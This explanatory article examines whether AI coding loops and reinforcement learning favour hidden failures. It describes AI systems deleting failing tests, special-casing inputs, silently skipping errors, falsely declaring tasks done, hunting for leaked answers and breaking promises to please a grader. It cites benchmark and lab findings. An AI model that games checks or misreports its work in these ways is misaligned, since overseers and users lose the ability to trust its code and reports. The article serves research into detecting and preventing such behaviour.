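# Does regenerating code until it works select for hidden failures?

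## What a regenerate-until-it-works loop is

A regenerate-until-it-works loop is a way of writing or repairing software with an AI system. Someone describes a problem, the system proposes a change to the code, and a person or program checks whether the change worked. If it didn't, the system receives the error message and proposes another change. This repeats until the error disappears or the tests pass. These systems are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and code that can write code on request.

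A regenerate-until-it-works loop is a selection process because it keeps whatever passes and discards the rest. It selects on what it can detect, which is usually whether an error appears. A change can remove the error with or without removing its cause. People disagree about whether stopping at the first pass favours changes that hide a fault over changes that repair it.

### The payments script

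A script adds up the payments in a file. The file contains three amounts (40.00; 12,50; 7.50), and the script crashes on the second because it is written with a decimal comma and the script can only read decimal points. Commas never mark thousands in these files, so the amount is clearly 12.50 and the correct total is 60.00. The owner gives the script and the error message to an AI system and asks for a fix.

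Each change the system proposes for this bug is an attempt. The check is whatever determines whether an attempt is accepted. It might be a test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. It might also be just the absence of an error message, or a person's glance at the screen.

Any of five attempts could end the loop. The system could convert the comma to a point before reading the number, which gives 60.00. It could wrap the conversion in a catch-all error handler, code that intercepts every kind of error, and skip the row, so the script prints 47.50. It could count the row as zero, which also prints 47.50. It could add a special case for the exact text "12,50", which prints 60.00 for this file but crashes on the next one, which contains 8,90. Or, if a test fails on this file and the system has access to the tests,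 it could delete the test, in which case the script would still crash but the test would no longer report it.

Which of these pass depends on the check:

| Attempt | No error message when the owner runs it | Editable test: the run must finish | Editable test: the total must be 60.00 | Held-out test: a new file containing 8,90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the comma | passes | passes | passes | passes |
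| Skip the row | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Count the row as zero | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Special-case "12,50" | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Delete the test | fails | passes | passes | fails |

Parsing the comma is a true fix because it passes the check and removes the cause of the failure. The other four leave the program wrong, so wherever they pass, they are hidden failures, meaning that the check doesn't detect them. A wrong program that a check accepts is also called a false positive. The last column stands for held-out tests, which the loop never uses and which someone runs afterwards to judge its output.

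Skipping the row, counting it as zero and deleting the test are all forms of symptom suppression, which removes the error message or failing test but leaves the fault that caused it. The special case is test overfitting, where code fits the tests that selected it but fails on other inputs. Skipping the row gives a wrong answer on the file that caused the crash, so a stricter test on that file catches it. The special case gives the right answer on that file, so only a new input will expose the problem. A stricter test doesn't help if the system can delete it, so the remedy for deletion is to keep the tests out of the system's reach.

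Reward hacking is a broader term, common in research on how AI systems learn, for scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to track. If the measure is the number of failing tests, deleting the failing test earns a perfect score, and so does adding a special case for it.

None of these terms implies an intention to deceive. A programmer unfamiliar with decimal commas might write the catch-all handler in good faith, and skipping unreadable rows is the right behaviour in some programs, such as one that reads messy log files. An AI system might also state openly that the script now skips rows it cannot read. Whatever the intent, the total is 12.50 too low and still passes the check. Whether a model ever hides a fault knowingly is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

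### Who runs the loop

In the simplest version, a person passes messages between a chat window and the running program. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, named this "vibe coding" in a February 2025 social media post. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) quotes the post at length. Karpathy writes that he accepts every change and no longer reads the diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed. When he gets error messages, "I just copy paste them in with no comment", which he says is usually enough. The check is whether another error message appears, so code that skips the payments row would pass.

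Not everyone who claims to be vibe coding works like this. Sarkar and Drosos analysed five recordings, about eight and a half hours long in total, of programmers thinking aloud as they worked. These programmers prompted, skimmed the code, tried out the application and prompted again, with some editing and debugging by hand. Their trust in the tool came from repeated checking. But all of them could program, and people who narrate their work on camera may well be more careful than people who don't. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) gives a bleaker picture, based on 101 blogs, articles and other practitioner sources. Many of the vibe coders in these sources skipped testing, used the output unchanged, or asked the AI tool to check it. However, the review excluded experienced developers who kept reviewing the code critically, which skewed its sample towards people who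 check less. Neither study can settle how common each style is.

An agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results without a person approving each step, so nobody has to carry the results back to the model. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes how the result of running a tool goes into the agent's context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, and shapes the next attempt. For example, the agent runs the payments test, gets the failure back, edits the script and runs the test again, perhaps a dozen times while its owner is away. A test suite is usually a stricter check than a glance. But an agent that can edit the script can often edit the tests too, so one possible attempt is to delete the failing test.

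Another program can then run the agent. According to VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name*, the open-source developer Geoffrey Huntley came up with the idea around May 2025 because he wanted to remove the delay of keeping a human in the loop. His technique, named after the Simpsons character Ralph Wiggum, is in its purest form one line of Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. It feeds the same file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an endless loop.

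Each pass starts with an empty context window. The agent reads the specifications and a running plan, picks the most important item, makes the change, runs the tests for that unit of code, and saves the result to the project's history if they pass. Huntley calls anything that can reject a bad change "backpressure", which includes type checkers and security scanners as well as tests. Willison, in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, describes the best-known product of such a loop, Cursed, a programming language that resembles Go but uses Gen Z slang for its keywords.

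Huntley sometimes wakes to a codebase that does not compile, which is at least a visible failure. He also found that Claude tended to write placeholder code, stubs that compile but do little. He added an instruction in capitals forbidding this, but the agent sometimes ignored it. His guess, which he has no measurements to support, is that the models learned in training to pursue a reward for code that compiles. Others have reached similar conclusions using more careful methods. To deal with the placeholders, he runs more passes that search for them and add them to the to-do list. He also has the agent write down why each test exists, because later passes start without that reasoning and must decide whether to fix a failing test, change it or delete it. He would not use Ralph on an existing codebase.

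According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025. Companies have since turned it into products. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin with 196,527 installs by early December 2026, feeds the agent the same prompt again whenever it tries to end a session, leaving all the changed files in place. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the agent outputs an agreed phrase such as "DONE". Unless the prompt ties that phrase to a test, the loop relies on the agent's own claim that it has finished. The plugin's instructions, which the critical post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* reproduces, therefore forbid the agent to output "a false promise statement", even if it believes the task is impossible. GitHub Next offers a similar tool, Autoloop, whose users set a goal and review the work when they like. One of its suggested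 goals is 100% test coverage, which a test suite can reach by running every line of a program without checking whether the results are correct.

*The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, a guide from the hosting company DreamHost, explains that the loop is appealing because it compares the agent's output with "something that can't lie like a test". A test that requires the payments script to finish does accurately show whether it finished, but it doesn't check the total.

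Karpathy's later project, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), applies the pattern to research instead of repair. An agent edits a single file of code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it did not train on. A change stays only if the score improves. The loop runs about a hundred experiments a night. It has no passing score at which to stop, since each accepted change sets a better score for the next one to beat. The evaluation code is in a separate file marked "do not modify", so the agent is at least not allowed to do the equivalent of deleting the test.

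*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a two-day run of 700 experiments that found 20 improvements. Selecting 20 changes from 700 experiments by a single metric can easily overfit to that metric. But the 20 changes also made a larger model train 11% faster, and the loop had not selected them on that model, so at least part of the gain was real. Karpathy has since argued that an agent swarm can do this for "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". The number of crashes is very efficient to evaluate, and three of the four hidden failures in the payments example reduce it to zero.

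### How often the loop appears

The widest count comes from *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a literature review of 266 sources up to 9 September 2026. Of these, 76 are peer-reviewed papers, and the rest are preprints, blogs and other practitioner material. Among the 172 sources that describe how people work, 98 (57%) report what the review calls an iterate-prompt-patch loop, in which people put errors or logs into the next prompt. This is the most common workflow pattern in the review. Automated validation is next, in 82 sources, so a good many vibe coders do more to check their code than glance at the result.

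The 57% is the share of sources on vibe coding that mention the loop, not the share of programming sessions that use it. Siddeeq and colleagues set aside two sources on AI-assisted programming in general and found that only 12 of the remaining 96 evaluated the loop.

Of the 96 sources they also examined on how sessions unfold, 49 describe repetitive cycles of prompting and patching that never converge. These cycles are visible failures, so they aren't evidence of hidden ones, which occur when a loop stops and everyone is satisfied with code that is still faulty. The 49 sources do show that long runs of attempts at one problem are a familiar experience, so there are many attempts to select from.

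The review's minimum definition of vibe coding requires only that a developer state intent in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. A stricter definition, closer to Karpathy's post, adds that the developer mostly skips line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the result based on how the program behaves. The risk is clearer under the stricter definition, because a total of 47.50 looks correct to a developer who judges the program by its behavior. Finding out how developers with different levels of experience handle this requires studying the developers themselves.

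### Three views of the problem

One view is that the loop itself causes the hidden failures. It accepts any attempt that passes, so wherever hidden failures are more likely than true fixes, it will return mostly hidden failures, even with a model that hasn't learned to hide anything. A short probability model makes this exact.

Another view is that the problem starts in training. Developers reward models for passing tests, so the models learn to pass them any way they can. On this view, the loop only gives models more chances to do so, and a single attempt could already reveal the habit.

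The remaining view is that the loop is sound and the checks are weak. Retrying until something passes is ordinary engineering, and if the check tested for the right total on files the system had never seen, the same loop would search for real fixes.

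## The case that the loop selects for hidden failures

Suppose the model that repairs the payments script has no tendency to hide failures, and the script's owner keeps the first attempt that passes the check. People who blame the loop argue that most of the repairs the owner keeps could still be hidden failures. Let p be the chance that an attempt is a true fix, and q the chance that it is a hidden failure. Otherwise, the attempt fails the check and the model tries again.

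### A single bug

Among the attempts that pass the check, the share of hidden failures is q/(p+q). Take a bug with p = 0.01 and q = 0.05. Out of 100 attempts, about 1 is a true fix, 5 are hidden failures, and the check rejects the other 94. Hidden failures are therefore only 5% of all attempts but 83% of the accepted ones.

Redrawing doesn't change this share. If every attempt is an independent draw, an attempt accepted on try 50 is exactly as likely to be a hidden failure as one accepted on try 1. Redrawing only changes the chance that something passes at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for this. With n tries, the chance of ending up with a true fix is

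p/(p+q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]

The first factor is the share of true fixes among accepted attempts, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. For the bug above, ten tries give an 8% chance of a true fix and a 38% chance of a hidden failure, and leave the bug open 54% of the time. A hundred tries raise those chances to 17% and 83%, and almost never leave the bug open. More tries never make a true fix less likely, but on this bug they mostly replace a failure the owner can see with a hidden one.

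A model can have a large q without being prone to hiding things. If the check accepts a fixed fraction f of wrong attempts, then q = f(1 − p), so a model that is usually wrong will have a fairly large q just because the check misses some of its many wrong attempts.

### Many bugs

Across many bugs, the share of accepted attempts that are hidden failures can rise with the number of tries, even though it stays constant for each bug. Take 1,000 easy bugs (p = 0.5, q = 0.05) and 1,000 hard ones (p = 0.01, q = 0.05). Each try leaves 45% of the open easy bugs and 94% of the open hard ones unsolved, so 1,000 × 0.45^4 = 41 easy bugs and 1,000 × 0.94^4 = 781 hard ones are still open at the start of try 5. On that try, the easy bugs yield 20.5 true fixes and 2.1 hidden failures, and the hard ones yield 7.8 and 39.0. In total, 41.1 of the 69.4 accepted attempts are hidden failures, or 59%.

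| Try | Easy bugs still open | Hard bugs still open | True fixes accepted on this try | Hidden failures accepted on this try | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 41 | 781 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 573 | 6.1 | 28.7 | 82% |
| All tries, with no limit | – | – | 1,076 | 924 | 46% |

With no limit on tries, the loop eventually closes every bug, but it leaves a hidden failure in 9% of the easy cases and 83% of the hard ones. There are equal numbers of each, so the overall share is 46%.

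In the top row, an owner who tries once and gives up has 510 true fixes, 100 hidden failures and 1,390 bugs still visibly open. In the bottom row, an owner who never gives up has no open bugs, but has 824 more hidden failures along with 566 more true fixes. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a hidden failure does. If it does as much harm as a true fix does good, the owner should stop after try 4, the last try that adds more true fixes than hidden failures.

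Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use essentially this model, and their experiments on coding benchmarks show the same rise. They describe it as an update of beliefs, in which each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. They also give estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a set of short Python problems. It succeeded on 87% of attempts at easy problems (58% of the set) and 13% at hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of its wrong answers. With these values, one rejection raises the chance that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%. The hidden share is 16% on the first try, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Current models would solve these problems much more often, but people now give them harder ones.

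An example from Iyengar suggests that it is realistic to divide problems into easy and hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally difficult, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Its actual solve rates give 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, reach the same conclusion by starting instead with the number of attempts a problem took and asking how far to trust the answer that finally passed. If a problem's pass rate is 1/N, and the check accepts a fixed fraction f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (N − 1)f/(1 − f). For a check that accepts 5% of wrong answers, this share is 5% at N = 2, 21% at N = 5 and 47% at N = 10. It reaches 100% at N = 20, because a model that was always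 wrong would have the same pass rate.

Rao and colleagues also had human experts re-check accepted answers to mathematics problems. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. This is good evidence for the pattern, although a mathematical answer reached by bad reasoning is not quite the same as a program that hides an error.

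But this rise depends on hidden failures outnumbering true fixes on the bugs that stay open longest. If q shrank in proportion to p on hard bugs, the hidden share would be the same on every try. It could even fall. Suppose half the bugs have a very weak check (p = 0.1, q = 0.6) and half a strong one (p = 0.1, q = 0.01). Code quickly passes the weak checks, usually with a hidden failure, so most of the bugs that remain have strong checks. The hidden share is then 75% on try 1 and 15% on try 5. So a late pass is suspicious if the bug was hard, but not if the check was strong, and the owner can't tell which it was from the number of tries alone.

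### Feedback, scores and silence

So far, every attempt has been a fresh draw from the same model, and the loop has kept the first attempt that passed. Real loops differ in ways that could make the problem worse.

Most of them feed the error message back to the model, which can use it to silence the error. In the payments script, the message includes the line that failed and the text that the script could not read. That is enough for the model to wrap the line in an error handler. To repair the line properly, the model also has to work out that commas in these files mark decimals. A failing test can reveal even more. If the message is "expected 60.00, got 47.50", the next attempt can pass by printing 60.00.

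But the same messages also help the model find true fixes. Seeing "12,50" in an error message is a strong hint about the cause. Feedback raises both p and q, and if it doubles both, the loop ends sooner with the same share of hidden failures. The share rises only if q grows by a larger factor than p. With p fixed at 0.1, a message that raises q from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the share from 33% to 67%. We can't tell from the algebra whether real error messages have this effect, because that depends on how models respond to them.

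Some loops keep the highest-scoring attempt instead of the first one that passes. This favours code that exploits the score, even if such code is very rare. Suppose one test in a suite of 20 is wrong. A true fix passes 19, while code that hard-codes the expected outputs passes all 20. A loop that accepts anything with at least 19 passes will usually return a true fix if true fixes are more common, but a loop that keeps the best score will return the hard-coded version whenever it has generated one.

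*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an invented example with five possible outputs. The output with the highest score appears in 0.5% of draws and has a true quality of only 0.1 out of 1. The output with the highest quality, 0.9, appears in 16% of draws but scores lower. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. Keeping the highest-scoring of 8 draws raises the average to 0.68, because the score is accurate for most of the outputs. With 100 draws the average falls to 0.29, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.10, because the draws then almost always include the top-scoring output.

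The shape of this curve depends on where the score is wrong. In another version of the example, the score overrates an output that is already common, and selection does harm from the start. If the score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks them correctly and selection does no harm. Iyengar finds that, in this kind of loop, the chance of a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. That share may be higher or lower than the share among all outputs that pass. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) suspect that some runs by real agents got stuck on code that exploited the tests because they kept the code with the best visible test score.

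Finally, silencing an error removes evidence that later rounds could use to fix the problem. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers stop raising errors when they detect a problem, so the software fails silently. Customers notice no difference at first, but their experience probably gets worse over time as more problems go undetected and so unfixed.

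The same thing can happen in a code loop. A catch-all handler around the part of the payments script that reads rows also catches errors with other causes. If a later change breaks date parsing, for example, the script will skip the affected rows too, and the owner will have no error message to paste into the next prompt. In the model, one hidden failure has raised q for every later change to that part of the script.

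In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, complains of a related problem, "silent failing", in agents that run for hours unattended. The agent declares success on a task it has failed, and its errors spread into dependent tasks. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement, but *Why Vibe Coding Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, also found that the most serious and common problems with five coding tools involved error handling and business logic, and were often silent.

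### Selection without intent

The argument depends only on p and q, so it requires no intent to deceive. Wahi argues that in optimization generally, keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate the results on the scorer's mistakes, whether or not anything in the process represents those mistakes. Wentworth argues that large organizations hide problems at every level without employees consciously trying to, because "selection pressure suffices".

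These writers address different problems. Stroebl and colleagues want to show that a weak model can't match a strong one just by trying more often. Rao and colleagues worry about training models on answers that took many attempts to find. Wentworth worries mainly about training on human ratings, which he thinks will fix some problems and make the rest much harder to see.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that it treats iteration as either working or failing, when iterative methods do "some work towards fixing the problem and some work towards hiding" it. The objection is clearly right for code, and the model already includes both effects, with p for fixing and q for hiding. The disagreement is therefore about their relative size, which has to be measured.

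### How strongly the loop selects

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which the probabilities have changed. If the loop runs until an attempt passes, it removes every failing attempt and multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by 1/(p+q). The selection pressure, measured as the divergence of the loop's output from the model's ordinary attempts, is therefore exactly −ln(p+q).

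For the easy bugs above, the pressure is −ln 0.55 = 0.60, and for the hard ones it is −ln 0.06 = 2.81. This is also the natural logarithm of the average number of tries needed, 1/(p+q), which is 1.8 for an easy bug and 16.7 for a hard one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a similar measure, the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of the chance of getting an outcome at least as good without optimization. On that scale, the hard bugs come to about 4 bits.

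For a loop that keeps the best of n attempts, the usual formula is ln n − (n−1)/n:

| Attempts drawn (n) | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |

Under this formula, pressure grows slowly, and going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only 2.3. The formula also overstates the pressure in some cases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) shows that it gives an upper bound, though other papers had assumed it was exact. In the paper's example, a model has only two equally likely outputs, and the true figure never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Pressure is also limited when a check only passes or fails code. Once the loop has found an attempt that passes, drawing more can't improve the score, so the pressure never exceeds −ln(p+q), however large n is.

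Neither measure shows whether the selection does any harm. Swapping the values for a hard bug, so that p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, leaves the pressure at 2.81 but lowers the hidden share from 83% to 17%. If p stays at 0.01 and the check is perfect, so that q = 0, the pressure rises to 4.61 because the loop must reject more attempts, yet there are no hidden failures. Comparing different methods by this measure is also risky. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a score, moved further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did for the same amount of improvement or over-optimization.

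Selection pressure increases the share of whatever code the check accepts, and the ratio of q to p determines what that code is. "More selection pressure" is therefore a poor summary of what is wrong with the loop.

### When the argument fails

The argument doesn't apply when q is close to zero. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. A loop that uses one can run any number of attempts without accepting an invalid proof. An imperfect check can also be good enough for a short loop. Iyengar proves that, over the same n tries, using an imperfect check instead of one that never accepts wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most n times the average rate at which the imperfect check accepts wrong answers. If the check accepts one wrong attempt in a thousand, ten tries lose at most one percentage point.

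But q has to be close to zero relative to p. Suppose better tests cut q on a hard bug from 0.05 to 0.005. A third of the accepted attempts would still be hidden failures, because true fixes are so rare. To bring that share down to 1%, q would have to be about 0.0001.

It also fails when true fixes are far more common than hidden failures. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the loop usually ends on the first try, and about 1% of what it accepts is a hidden failure. Someone who mostly asks for routine repairs may therefore get good results from the loop and be right to trust it. But that experience doesn't carry over to the rare bug that takes many tries. If only one bug in a hundred is hard, and the rest are easy in the sense of the table, hidden failures make up 10% of everything the loop accepts but 43% of what it accepts on try 10.

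The last exception is feedback that raises p faster than q. In the probability model, rejected attempts don't improve later ones, but a person debugging a program learns from each failure, and a language model that sees the error may do so too. Suppose that on a hard bug each error message doubled p, from 0.01 up to a maximum of 0.64, while q stayed at 0.05. Then 27% of such bugs would end in a hidden failure, instead of 83%. Later tries would be the most trustworthy, the opposite of what happens with blind redrawing. This benefit depends on whether the language model uses the message to find the cause or to make the message go away, which is partly a result of its training.

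## The case that training teaches models to hide failures

The probability model takes q, the chance that an attempt is a hidden failure, as given. People who blame training want to explain where q comes from. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually depends on whether the tests pass. If the tests accept some wrong programs, the model can learn to write wrong programs of that kind. It might then skip the unreadable row in the payments script on its first attempt, even if the owner never regenerates the code.

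Nobody seriously disputes that training can teach models to hide failures. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. It is still unclear how much of q this effect accounts for.

### One training step

Suppose a developer uses the payments script as a training task, and the only test checks that the script finishes. In the setup that *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes, a change earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Of the model's eight attempts, one parses the comma, two skip the row and five crash. The three that finish each earn 1, so the average reward is 0.375.

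A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with that average. The version in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) simply subtracts the average from each reward, so each passing attempt scores +0.625 and each crash −0.375. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

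The true fix and each of the two hidden failures get the same score, so skipping the row gets a total push of 1.25 and parsing the comma gets 0.625. In a simplified model that can adjust the three outcomes separately, many small steps like this raise the hidden share of passing attempts from 67% to 86% by the time the model passes 95% of the time. If the model had started with two true fixes for every hidden failure, the same steps would have raised the share of true fixes from 67% to 86%. Training on a weak test amplifies whichever kind of pass was more common at the start. The owner's loop doesn't do this, because redrawing leaves the ratio of q to p unchanged for any one bug.

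If the test instead required a total of 60.00, only parsing the comma would earn a reward. The one attempt that did so would score +0.875, and each attempt that skipped the row would score −0.125. If all eight attempts pass, every score is zero, so training does not move a model that always passes a weak test any closer to the true fix.

Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that exposed the bug, which a program then checked, or answer "correct", which they deliberately rewarded without checking. At the start, one model found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts on buggy programs. If the reward is 1 for a confirmed bug and more than 0.735 for answering "correct", that model would get more reward on average by calling every buggy program correct.

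The same comparison covered two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed when the honest answer earned more reward on average at the start, and in six of the seven conditions it collapsed when the honest answer earned sufficiently less. But when honesty was rewarded at three times the break-even rate, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed. This is some evidence that a model can hold the information and still give the answer that earns more reward, though the setting was built to reward that behavior.

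### Predictions that separate the two views

A check that misses some mistakes will produce hidden failures whatever the model's training, so finding a few on the first attempt doesn't settle anything. The two views differ on what else should be true:

| | If only the loop selects for hiding | If training also teaches hiding |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | Hidden failures are ordinary mistakes that the check misses | Hidden failures are more common than the model's ability would explain |
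| Different models in the same loop | More able models hide fewer failures | Models of similar ability differ widely, depending on their training |
| Tasks without tests | Nothing selects for the look of success | The habit carries over to summaries and reports |
| Retraining with a different reward | Matters only if it changes the model's ability | Changes how often the model hides failures |

### The same conditions for every model

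*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tools and multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, but also shortcuts, such as using an answer file that wasn't mentioned in the instructions or inventing the output of a slow step. A model could run many commands within the 15-minute limit, but nobody sent a failed attempt back for another try.

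DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also solved more of the tasks, 81.2% against 77.8%, so lack of ability doesn't explain its shortcuts. OpenAI's o3, among the most successful models at 87.9%, took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs.

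This is the best-known evidence for the training view, but it has gaps. The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, although Thaman counts reinforcement learning as part of their training too, so it evidently does not always lead to shortcuts. Some runs that used a shortcut also produced a correct result, so the shortcut rates don't measure how often failures were hidden.

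Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the shortcuts. The rate rose for all 13 models, to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to between 1% and 2% for the two Claude models. If hidden failures follow the same pattern, q rises on hard tasks while p falls, and people retry hard tasks most.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models on 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Each model had three runs per problem, with the same tools and instructions. Gui cut off the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the machine. The searches typically began when an honest attempt stalled, and were concentrated on the hardest problems. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did nothing beyond ordinary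 inspection.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That would explain why they searched even where searching was useless, but Gui studied finished models, not their training. The searches are also questionable evidence of hiding, because a model that finds and copies the project's own repair has delivered a real fix. The study does support the more general claim that models will try to pass in ways their developers didn't intend.

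A clean result in one environment may not hold in another. Naman Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, reported in 2026 that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark built from real bugs. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Model families also seem to differ in how readily they learn reward hacking. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the group had expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise reward hacking from one coding problem to another. When it trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised reward hacking much more readily.

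### Tasks without tests

If models learn a general habit of looking successful, it should appear in work that no test covers. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that it does. He calls the habit "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the AI acts as if it aims to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well.

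In his most detailed example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

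Another time, an AI ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors and failed, but the AI reported that the task was done. On a small research project, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Greenblatt also tried requiring the agent to output an exact phrase before it could stop, much as the Ralph Loop plugin does. The agent sometimes output the phrase when it was false.

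He mostly blames how developers grade hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices a visible failure but not a missing part, a model scores better by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it than by trying and failing. He guesses that a jumble of learned heuristics, which he compares to subconscious drives, produces most of the behaviour, and he doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

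Greenblatt acknowledges that his account rests mostly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for unusually hard, hard-to-check work, often in systems that run for a long time without supervision. He expects these problems to be much less common in ordinary programming that a person follows closely. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much is misaligned behaviour and how much is lack of skill. For work as demanding relative to the models as his was, he gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone.

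Thaman recorded no shortcuts by Opus 4.5 on standard tasks, but a program could check the result of every task in that benchmark. Greenblatt's complaints are mostly about work that no program can check. Both accounts could be right, because a developer could train a model to stop taking the shortcuts that tests detect without stopping it from overselling its work.

A more controlled study comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined snapshots of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what the model believed the grader, the program that scores its work, would reward.

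To find out, they trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

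| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't create the behaviour. The belief that honesty would score well changed it. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

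This supports the prediction that the habit spreads beyond passing tests, because test suites don't measure whether a model keeps its promises. But the evidence comes from a single training run, on mostly short tasks, and the increase was clear in only some of the coding evaluations. The snapshots also hadn't had the safety training that a released model gets.

### What happens when the reward changes

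Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, deliberately trained four models with a test program that code could fool. They used a stricter program, which did not affect the reward, to check which solutions worked. The models first learned about the test program's weaknesses, either from their instructions or from documents in earlier training.

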